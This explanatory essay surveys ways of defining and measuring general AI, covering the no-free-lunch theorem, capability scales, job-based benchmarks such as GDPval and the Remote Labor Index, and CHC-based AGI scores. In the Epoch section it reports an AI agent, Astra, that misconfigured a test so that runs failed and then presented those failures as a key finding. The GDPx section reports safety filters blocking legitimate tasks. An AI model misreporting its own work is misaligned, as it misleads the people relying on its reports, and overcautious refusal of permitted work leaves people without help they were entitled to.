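Some critics doubt that general ability is possible, and cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem is, roughly, that all methods of searching for the best solution to a problem perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, with each problem given the same weight.

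The same reasoning applies to prediction. Suppose a forecaster sees whether it rained on Monday and Tuesday and has to predict Wednesday. There are eight possible three-day sequences of wet and dry days. The rules "the same as yesterday" and "the opposite of yesterday" are each right in four of them, so they do equally well if all eight are equally likely. In a real town, wet days tend to follow wet days, so the first rule does better. It would do worse in a town where wet and dry days alternated.

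The theorem implies that no method is superior without some assumption about which problems will arise. But the problems people actually face are a small and highly patterned part of all possible problems, and the theorem doesn't imply that all methods are equally good at those. Nor does it imply that a specialist must beat a generalist on them, or that one system cannot learn everything a person can. It also doesn't make all agents equal on Legg and Hutter's measure, because that measure gives simple environments more weight than complex ones.

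*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* uses the theorem to argue against definitions of general AI that cover anything computable. It adds that a system dividing finite energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. This is a good reason not to demand excellence at everything. It is a weaker objection to a scale like Legg and Hutter's, on which a system can get a middling score without excelling everywhere. It is weaker still against the versatility criterion, which requires only a finite human range.

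The energy argument also assumes that each task needs its own share of the energy, but someone who learns to read can use that skill in law, cookery and history. The paper says that training on several tasks can help when they have a common structure but can hurt when they conflict. It predicts that a system that both folds laundry and predicts protein structures will be worse at proteins than a specialist like Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, unless the system contains specialised parts. A system with specialised parts could still meet the criterion if it could take on new tasks without engineers building a new part for each.

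### Whether people are general

The same paper argues that human intelligence is itself specialised. Its authors include Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former Meta researcher. They say people who call human intelligence general may mean either that an educated person can do many kinds of things or that people can specialise in whatever they choose.

One reply to the claim about educated people is to suggest asking such a person to play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. This reply confuses versatility with proficiency. Someone who plays chess badly, sings a little and cooks passable meals has a wide range of abilities, even if none of them is impressive.

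They answer the claim about specialising with the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best human chess player ever. He has adapted to chess about as well as a person can, yet programs that are not especially hard to write play far better. From this they conclude that people are bad at chess and that Carlsen looks good only beside other people. They think evolution made people good at tasks that mattered for survival and left them unable to reach a high level at many others, such as echolocation, at which people cannot match bats. On this view, people feel general because they cannot see their own limitations.

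LeCun had made much the same case on a podcast in 2025. In The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he says people are weak at chess because they lack the memory to search through possible moves. Hassabis replied publicly that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He granted that any finite system must specialise somewhat in the problems it learns from. But he argued that the human brain is approximately a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. Such a system, he said, could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

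The argument from Turing machines is too weak to establish versatility, because an old home computer with unlimited memory and the right program could also compute anything computable, and nobody would call it versatile for that reason. The criterion concerns what a system can learn with a realistic amount of time and teaching. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* similarly replies that people, with finite memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

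The small share of all possible problems that people can solve is also a misleading measure. Nearly all possible problems match answers to questions arbitrarily, with no pattern to learn, and no person or machine could handle more than a few of them. Hassabis's point about invention is better evidence. People did not evolve to read, do calculus or land an aeroplane, yet ordinary people learn to do these things. Evolution evidently gave people abilities that extend well beyond the tasks that shaped them. LeCun and his co-authors grant much of this, since they describe people as able to learn "a wide range of incredible things". The remaining disagreement is largely about whether to call that range "general".

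They also consider human breadth a poor target because some useful tasks lie outside it. They would rather aim for systems that can learn to beat people at any human task and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. That may well be a better goal for engineers, but human breadth can still be a useful standard of comparison. Human height is not special either, and one can still ask whether a tree is as tall as a person. Unlike height, though, the human range is not easy to measure.

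Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, took the opposite side in a 2026 comment in *Nature*. According to Erika Johnson, who described the comment for the university, they argue that general intelligence does not require perfection or universality, since no individual can do every cognitive task. People cannot control eight arms independently, as an octopus can, but they are no less general for it. Chen and colleagues define breadth as ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. They conclude that current language models have general intelligence insofar as individual people do.

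Their positive conclusion is less secure than their point about universality, because it depends on which domains are listed and what counts as enough in each. They set out three tiers of evidence: the first starts with basic literacy and adequate conversation, the expert tier includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Johnson reports that they think leading models already meet the first two. But the expert tier has the same weakness as the Marcus-Brundage list, since most people would fail it and a model could pass it without being able to learn an unfamiliar job.

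The authors also cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, to show that general intelligence doesn't require a capable body. The example supports leaving physical tasks out of a test of cognitive versatility, but it doesn't show that they lie outside the human range, because Hawking's disability reduced what he could do.

### Levels of generality

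If generality comes in degrees, a scale may be more useful than a yes-or-no test. The older division into narrow and general AI already depended on the range of tasks a system could do. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* notes that for the futurist Ray Kurzweil, a narrow AI could equal or surpass people at its particular function but lacked the ability to do many other things.

Morris and colleagues developed the 2023 DeepMind scale. It keeps the division between narrow and general systems and adds levels of performance. The examples date from 2023, although the team later renamed the fourth level, originally called "Virtuoso".

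| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Online services in which people do the tasks |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
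| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

"Levels of AGI" rates a general system by the level it reaches on most tasks, so the system can be much better at a few. The paper rated the leading language models of September 2023 as Emerging overall, because it judged them Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks.

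This scale's main advantage is that it separates breadth from proficiency, so an excellent chess program cannot count as a general AI. Its main weakness is the word "most", because the scale has no list of tasks. Morris and colleagues also leave open whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory. They expect the necessary pass rate to be very high but probably below 100%, and decline to name a figure. They also say that finding tasks that people can typically do but a system cannot would show that the system has not reached a given level. But if the pass rate is below 100%, a few such tasks would not be enough, and the scale doesn't specify how many would be. Current models are far stronger than those of 2023, but the scale alone is not enough to determine which level they have reached.

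*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* praises the scale for treating generality explicitly, but says the relation between percentiles and levels needs more detail. It also notes that no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels or the choice of benchmarks, and that both remain tied to Google DeepMind, which wrote the scale. This matters because Google DeepMind also builds systems that the scale would rate, and a small change to the task list can turn a fail into a pass, as in the village example.

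Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to the division into narrow and general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they argue that generality is a matter of degree and that forecasting a system's effects requires knowing how general it is. They propose five levels above zero:

- G.1: the agent masters one task, such as a single game, and cannot transfer the skill even to closely related tasks. They put AlphaGo here.
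- G.2: it masters a closely related set of tasks, such as board games. They put Waymo's self-driving car here, because driving combines several tasks.
- G.3: it works successfully in several domains that need different mental abilities, such as language and logic. They put ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet here.
- G.4: it works successfully in the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5: it can do all human cognitive tasks.

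Their objection applies more to the DeepMind table than to the definition behind it. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, and a range can be wider or narrower. But their table puts every system in one of two columns, so it cannot show that one narrow system has ten times the range of another. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a column between the two and puts the medical systems MedPrompt and MedGemini there.

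Five levels give more detail, but mostly about narrower systems. G.3 covers a few domains and G.4 covers most of them, and the disputed systems fall in that range. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both get G.3, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel credit Claude with stronger reasoning and the ability to operate a computer. Ana would also get G.3 if judged on her two trades. She might reach G.4 if judged on what she could learn, but no one would reach G.5, which requires the abilities of all people together.

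The levels also mix breadth with other qualities. G.1 and G.2 require mastery, so a system that played a hundred different games badly would not clearly fit any level. G.1 also depends on whether skills transfer, not just on how many tasks the agent can do. The counting problem also recurs, because nobody can tell whether a system has reached "the majority" of human domains without first deciding how to divide human activity into domains.

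*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a Google-led successor to the DeepMind scale, tries to supply the missing content with a taxonomy of human mental abilities. The other obvious source is paid work.

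## Drawing the tasks from paid work

Nilsson's employment test takes its tasks from the labour market and measures progress by the fraction of paid jobs that machines can do acceptably. To illustrate the range, Nilsson picked 22 entries from America's Job Bank, a list of more than 1,500 jobs. They included financial examiner, proofreader, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor.

One strength of the test is that the list comes from outside AI research. People drew it up to match workers with vacancies, so they had no reason to favour tasks that suit machines. It also settles how finely to divide the work. If the list counts bookkeeping as one job, a developer cannot raise a machine's score by splitting it into payroll, invoices and tax returns. (Another list may divide work differently. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, has only about 1,000 entries.)

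The test also has a natural standard of performance, because employers already decide which work is good enough to pay for. That standard is usually well short of excellence. A hotel receptionist, for example, has to get the bookings right but does not have to be the best in the country.

The range is still very wide. At least eight of Nilsson's 22 jobs are mainly manual, so software without a body could do at most 14 of them (64%).

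### What a list of jobs leaves out

People do many things that nobody pays them for, such as bringing up their own children, settling family quarrels and learning a card game a friend has just invented. Some of these have a paid counterpart, as childcare does in a nanny's work, but learning the card game has none, even though picking up new games is a fairly good example of versatility.

Jobs also change when machines arrive. The computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did. Automatic telephone exchanges replaced switchboard operators, but they could not greet a caller or look up a forgotten number. A tester who counts the jobs that no longer need people would therefore credit machines with tasks they cannot do.

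An up-to-date list of human jobs can also understate what machines can do. Suppose there are ten jobs and machines learn four of them. If employers then stop hiring people for those four, the list shrinks to the six that machines can't do. The score falls from 40% to zero although the machines are as good as before. To avoid this, the tester should add new jobs to the list without deleting old ones.

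Doing a job's tasks is also different from holding the job. *Beyond the Turing Test*, from Am I Stronger Yet?, treats whether an AI can "hold down a job" as the key question. A paralegal drafts documents, but she also notices that a deadline is close, remembers what the client said in March and asks for help when two instructions conflict. A tester who gives a machine a complete brief and all the right files has already done some of the paralegal's work.

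Reliability also matters more over a whole job. If a machine does each task acceptably 95% of the time and the job involves 20 tasks a week, only about 36% of weeks will pass without a failure. People make mistakes too, but they often notice and fix them before anyone else sees the work.

Some definitions of general AI avoid these problems by leaving jobs out. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines general AI as a system that matches most human experts at most of the intellectual work people do on a computer. He notes that this excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

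### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

The best-known benchmark of this kind is GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations, including software developers, lawyers, nurses and mechanical engineers, from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, OpenAI chose the occupations that earn the most in total wages and consist mainly of digital work, using O*NET's descriptions to decide which ones were mainly digital.

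Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a brief, often with reference files, and requires a finished product such as a report or a spreadsheet. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's product with a professional's, without knowing which was which. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

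In the first GDPval results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came top with 47.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 38.8%. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The scores it published for Astra in September do not include GDPval. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark that covers many kinds of work.

The Remote Labor Index produced very different results. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, released it in October 2025. They started from the categories of work on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and left out work that requires being physically present or talking with the client. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in 23 categories such as architecture, animation, product design and game development. Half the projects had taken the freelancer more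 than 11.5 hours, and the average was about 29 hours.

Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the machine's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best system in the first round was Manus, an agent, meaning a model that works through a task step by step using software tools. It succeeded on 2.5% of projects, and GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7%. By early 2026 the best score was only about 4%, although developers have since replaced the models behind those results.

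GPT-5 matched or beat a professional in 38.8% of comparisons on one benchmark and produced acceptable work for 1.7% of projects on the other. The scoring probably explains only part of this gap, because both benchmarks compare the machine's work with a professional's and count equal quality as a success.

The choice of work probably explains more. GDPval's products are mostly documents, spreadsheets and slides, which suit a language model. Many of the freelance projects call for video, sound or three-dimensional models, which have to be repeatedly watched or listened to and corrected as they are made. The freelance projects are also longer, averaging 29 hours compared with about seven for GDPval. The evaluators found 45.6% of the failures to be below professional quality and 35.7% to be incomplete.

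The two benchmarks also sample work differently. GDPval starts from the total wages of large occupations and represents a lawyer's or nurse's job by the tasks that produce a digital file. The Remote Labor Index starts from complete projects that a client can buy from a freelancer. Neither is a random sample of jobs, and both leave out manual work. Even if we accept both sets of results, the combined score depends on the proportion of tasks from each. GPT-5 would score about 20% with equal numbers of tasks from each, but about 35% with nine GDPval tasks for every freelance project.

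Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a third sample in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and quantitative trading. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 19.3%, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 at 16.4%. The researchers think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, as GDPval does, because AI's impact is very uneven across the economy and the most expensive models will be worth paying for only in some fields. They therefore left out industries such as government and real estate.

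This is a reasonable way to track the strongest models, but it makes GDPx a poor test of versatility. If a person could design chips and trade shares but could not learn to let flats, the benchmark would miss that gap by design. Kan and colleagues also warn that safety filters reduced some models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment by blocking tasks. An employer would count a blocked task as a failure, but a tester measuring the range of a model's abilities should report refusals separately.

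### Work at Epoch AI and OpenAI

Another approach is to study one workplace closely. Epoch AI, a research group, gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to a model.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%. They warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every product if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what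 the models could do.

In a second round in November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had difficulty picking out the key findings. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

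This is good evidence that a model can score highly on benchmarks and still produce work that an employer would send back. But the zero excludes a basic chart-making task, which Epoch had removed from the October evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try and Epoch had partly automated the work. Under the employment test, that task would count in the machine's favour. Epoch is also a specialised employer, and most versatile people would probably fail its research tasks on their first day.

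According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that from 1 August to 18 October its agents succeeded without human help 79% of the time when its own researchers asked them to monitor training runs for problems. The estimate was 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

Both kinds of task belong to the same workplace, so a single success rate for "AI research" would depend heavily on the mix of tasks. The agents would succeed about 68% of the time if 80% of a researcher's requests were for monitoring and 20% for serving code, and about 36% of the time if those proportions were reversed.

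OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November report from which these figures come, also tracks longer tasks. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight hours. EconoTimes adds OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the increase may not be due to better agents alone. The figures also cover only the work that researchers chose to hand over. If researchers chose only tasks they expected agents to complete, a high success rate would be little evidence that agents could do the rest of the job.

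### Why length is not breadth

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its researchers time people with the relevant expertise on a collection of tasks, run a model on the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. If a model succeeds on 80% of the tasks that take people one hour, 50% of those that take eight hours and 20% of those that take forty, its 50% time horizon is eight hours. The eight hours refer to how long people take, and the model may finish much sooner.

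Time horizons have grown quickly. The best models had a horizon of about one hour in March 2025, and AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that horizons doubled about every 3.6 months and reached up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers.

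This is an impressive result, but most of METR's tasks involve software. A system that could complete a forty-hour programming project and do nothing else would have a long time horizon and almost no breadth, while one that could do any fifteen-minute task in any office would have a short time horizon but might be far more versatile. Human jobs vary in the same way, since a novelist may spend two years on one task and a school secretary may do thirty different tasks in a morning.

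The time a task takes does not show how hard it is to learn. METR times people who already have the expertise, so its times exclude their training. An experienced doctor may read a scan in two minutes after ten years of study, while a beginner could spend forty hours addressing envelopes after a minute of instruction.

People often apply METR's results beyond software engineering. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to posts about the graph that suggest AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, since the underlying benchmark measures software engineering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a clear acceleration in METR's time horizons and two other measures, but warned that these measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and have deliberately tried to improve performance. The trend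 may not hold for other work.

Results from METR's newer tasks support this caution. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks depend on judgement and are hard to check automatically.

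One could adapt the method to measure breadth by estimating a separate time horizon for each of, say, fifty occupations and counting how many exceed one day. That would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. Repeating this for all fifty occupations would cost about fifty times as much.

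### Adding a training period

All these benchmarks measure what a system can do when the test begins, whereas employers expect to train most new staff. This is a serious objection to using them for the versatility criterion. Foresight Institute's *AI* links the "Nilsson Test" to a standard of doing the range of things people do and learning them the way people learn them, but current work benchmarks test only whether a system can do the tasks.

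A score may therefore underrate a system that would have learned the job in two weeks, or overrate one whose developers prepared it for that kind of work. OpenAI says it gave Astra "targeted training for professional environments". That is sensible for a product, but it makes Astra's results on professional tasks weak evidence of how it would handle a trade nobody had prepared it for.

The scores are still relevant despite this objection, because versatility includes the tasks a system can already do. A machine that does a job well on its first day doesn't need a training period to prove that it could learn the job. But when a system fails a job, its score doesn't show whether it could learn. A system that scores 20% might improve rapidly with a little help, or it might make the same mistakes every week.

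Suppose system A does 60% of a job's tasks acceptably on the first day and 62% after four weeks of training. System B goes from 20% to 75%, and human trainees go from 15% to 80% on average. A benchmark without training would rank A far above B. But B's gain of 55 points is much closer to the trainees' 65 than A's gain of 2, and after four weeks B also does more of the tasks acceptably than A.

Epoch's graphics task gives a small hint of what such a test might show. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's style, but it still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. They report that models were generally worse at picking up patterns from examples than at clearly defined work like coding. But a new designer would normally get comments on her first attempt and try again, perhaps several times over her first month. The task did not show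 how the model would respond to comments and further attempts.

A proper test would need to give the machine roughly what a new employee gets: the same manuals, the same past work to study, and a supervisor who answers questions and corrects mistakes. The supervisor should be someone who knows the job, not an engineer who rewrites the harness whenever the machine fails. The tester would record the supervisor's hours, since a machine that needs ten times as much help as a person has not passed on equal terms. It is harder to decide how much help to allow and whether the machine's earlier training should count toward that limit.

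The machine would also have to remember what it was taught. OpenAI says that in Codex, its coding tool, Astra can keep notes when a session exceeds the amount of text the model can handle at once, and can search earlier parts of the session. Such notes might be enough for a firm's filing rules. They may help less with learning to see that a chart is cluttered, because a person can write down "keep charts simple" and still make bad ones.

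At the end of the training period, the tester should set new tasks from the same job, so that copying the practice answers is not enough. Some should involve a change, such as a new refund policy or a client who alters the order halfway through. Testing an untrained copy of the machine on the same tasks would help show whether the trained copy had gained anything from its training.

The human baseline should come from trainees with similar schooling who go through the same programme. Some of them will fail or leave, and the results should include them, because a machine shouldn't have to succeed at every job when people don't. The tester should draw the jobs at random from a long list and keep them secret until the training begins. Otherwise developers could prepare for the jobs, and the test would measure that preparation.

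The main obstacle is cost. With 30 jobs, five trainees for each and 12 weeks of full-time training, the human baseline alone would take 72,000 hours of paid training. The tester could reduce this to 6,000 hours by choosing jobs that people learn in a week, but that would leave out most skilled work. Adding the machine to training programmes that employers already run would be cheaper, because the tester would not have to pay the human trainees.

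A successful trial shows only that the machine can learn one job at a time. To test for an educable system in Nilsson's sense, the tester would have to move the same machine from job to job and let it keep its memory. After the tenth job, the tester could send it back to the first and compare it with people who had been away from that job for as long.

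## Drawing the tasks from tests of human abilities

Any list of jobs goes out of date, and a machine's score depends heavily on which jobs are on it. A tester could instead list the abilities that people use in many jobs. A nurse, a bookkeeper and a tour guide all have to read, remember what a colleague told them last week and deal with situations nobody prepared them for. If the tester could measure a short list of such abilities, the results might show how a machine would do at thousands of tasks it had never attempted.

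José Hernández-Orallo prefers this approach in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter in an OECD volume. He distinguishes skills, such as playing the guitar or programming in Python, from abilities, the more basic capacities that allow someone to acquire skills. He also argues against single-task tests by pointing out that computers took about 20 years to get from superhuman chess to human-level Go, and that the programs that succeeded at Go used completely different methods.

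A test of the abilities behind learning should therefore suit the versatility criterion better than a test of skills already learned. But the tester still needs a list of those abilities and some reason to think it is the right one.

### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

AI researchers have borrowed most directly from the list of human abilities in Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The list comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well.

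Suppose a thousand people take four tests: vocabulary, history questions, mentally rotating shapes and solving mazes. For each pair of tests, a psychologist calculates the correlation, which is 1 if the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no such relation. Vocabulary and history correlate at 0.7, shapes and mazes at 0.6, and every other pair at 0.3. A simple explanation is that the first two tests depend on one broad ability, acquired knowledge, and the other two on another, visual processing. People who do well on one pair also tend to do slightly better on the other, so a general factor may affect all four.

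CHC theory arranges the results of many such studies in three levels. The general factor is at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and short-term memory are in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities are at the bottom. The number of broad abilities depends on the version. Hernández-Orallo lists ten, while *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) takes 16, including smell, touch and bodily movement, from work by the psychologist Kevin McGrew.

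The theory has strong support as a description of people. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, and note that almost all major clinical intelligence tests now follow it, explicitly or implicitly. But that support comes from differences between people, so it doesn't establish that machines' abilities fall into the same groups.

### The AGI score

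Hendrycks, McGrew and colleagues chose ten abilities from the theory and made each worth 10% of an overall "AGI score". A system that scored 100% would be a general AI by their definition.

| Ability | An example of what the tester asks for | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | The typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
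| Mathematics | The answer to a probability problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | A travel plan that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | A short list of numbers, extended and then reversed | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | The name of a person met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | As many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | The number of people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
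| Auditory processing | A transcript of a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | An immediate "hello" after reading an instruction | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability is divided into narrower parts, each worth a fixed number of points. In long-term memory retrieval, for example, GPT-5 got four of the six points for quickly producing ideas and names, and none of the four points for not making things up. Its three points for speed came from reading, writing and simple arithmetic, and it got none for the other seven parts, such as reaction time and moving a pointer.

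The definition describes each task and gives a few examples, but it has no fixed set of questions. Testers grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat success on a particular dataset as necessary for a task but not sufficient. This approach makes it harder for a developer to raise the score by training on particular questions, but two graders can give the same model different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and expect readers to judge whether a grader has been reasonable.

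The definition leaves out specialised know-how, such as drafting patents or designing bridges, as well as motor skill and touch. The authors say the score doesn't directly predict automation, and they acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and that the knowledge questions cover only some subjects.

The test's largest problem as a measure of versatility is that few of its points depend on learning. The abilities most relevant to picking up a new job are probably on-the-spot reasoning and long-term memory storage. A system that scored zero on both could still get 80% overall, even though it couldn't work out an unfamiliar procedure or remember one the next day. In the part of the test most like learning from a supervisor, the system must infer an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". That part is worth only one point, which GPT-5 didn't get.

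### Results since GPT-5

Developers have since replaced both models. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed total scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so evidence about newer systems has to come from tests of particular abilities.

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expected ordinary engineering to close most of GPT-5's gaps. On a set of spatial reasoning problems, for example, GPT-4o had scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%. But they thought long-term memory storage would need a breakthrough, perhaps one about as large as the first models that reasoned at length before answering. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, put the chance of a publicly released model scoring above 95% on it at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. In a later note on the essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more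 confident in this forecast.

Scores on memory benchmarks are now high. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes a memory module, software outside the model that saves information from conversations and retrieves it when the model needs it. With this module, the best system scored 95.6% on LongMemEval and 93.6% on LoCoMo, two benchmarks that ask questions about conversations spread over many sessions. According to *When Does Memory Help* (2026), LongMemEval also tests whether a system can track when things happened, replace outdated facts and decline to answer when it lacks the information. Its conversations run to about 115,000 tokens (short pieces of text), roughly the length of a novel.

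This is much better than having no lasting memory, but it doesn't justify full marks for memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues also ask whether a system can remember a film, redraw a layout it saw the day before and keep applying a user's corrections without being reminded. *When Does Memory Help* points out that benchmarks like LongMemEval grade only answers, while its own benchmark, MERIT, checks what the system does. A system might correctly answer that a client has moved and still send the parcel to the old address. A novel's worth of conversation is also much less than an employee takes in over a year. Even the full ten points for memory storage would raise GPT-5's total only to 67%.

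### Combining ten scores into one

GPT-5's scores range from 0 to 10 out of 10 across the abilities, but a system that scored 5 or 6 on every ability could have the same total of 57%. The total is a plain sum, so a strength in one ability can fully make up for a weakness in another. For example, losing four points for reasoning and gaining four for general knowledge leaves the total unchanged.

The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, allows less compensation. Doubling one score makes up for halving another, but nothing can make up for a zero, because the product is then zero. The minimum counts only the weakest ability, so it allows no compensation. GPT-5 gets zero by both rules because it scores zero on memory storage.

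The effect of giving GPT-5 a few points for memory storage, with its other scores unchanged, shows how much the rules differ:

| Rule | No points (as published) | One point | Three points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 57% | 58% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 49% | 54% |
| Minimum | 0% | 10% | 30% |

Under the geometric mean, the first point for memory raises the score by 49 percentage points, and the next two together raise it by only about five. A grader unsure whether to give that first point would be deciding almost the whole result.

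Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise. He starts from a family of averages that includes all three rules:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p controls how much a high score in one ability can make up for a low score in another. If p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, which is equivalent to the sum. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and as p approaches −∞, it approaches the lowest score. Fourati calculates M(p) for values of p between −1 and 1 and averages the results, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

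He argues that abilities depend on one another. Reasoning requires working memory, for example, and a complex system is often only as good as its weakest part. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest components, and warn that a system with a score of 90% but no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total.

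Fourati's figures depend heavily on how he handles scores of zero. To avoid multiplying by zero, he replaces each one with one millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. (He also starts from a total of 58%, not 57%.) Using one thousandth instead would raise the geometric mean to about 31% without any improvement in GPT-5's memory.

As further support, he notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, because a benchmark's designers can lower its scores by choosing harder puzzles. Hernández-Orallo points out more generally that 90% on an image test and 72% on a language test are on different scales and cannot be averaged. Converting them to percentiles of human performance helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, because when people differ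 very little on a test, small differences in performance become large differences in rank.

The strict rules also score some people far too low. A deaf historian would get zero for auditory processing, and so zero overall by the geometric mean or the minimum, although she could learn many jobs. The sum is too lenient on a historian with severe amnesia, who could get 90% although he would have great difficulty learning most new jobs. No single value of p treats both historians sensibly. A better rule for versatility might require a minimum level of memory storage and reasoning, while letting strengths make up for weaknesses in the senses.

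GPT-5's score also depends on how the abilities are weighted. Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to prioritise breadth, and concede that other weights could be reasonable. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each, and the other seven shared the remaining 40%, its score would be 74%.

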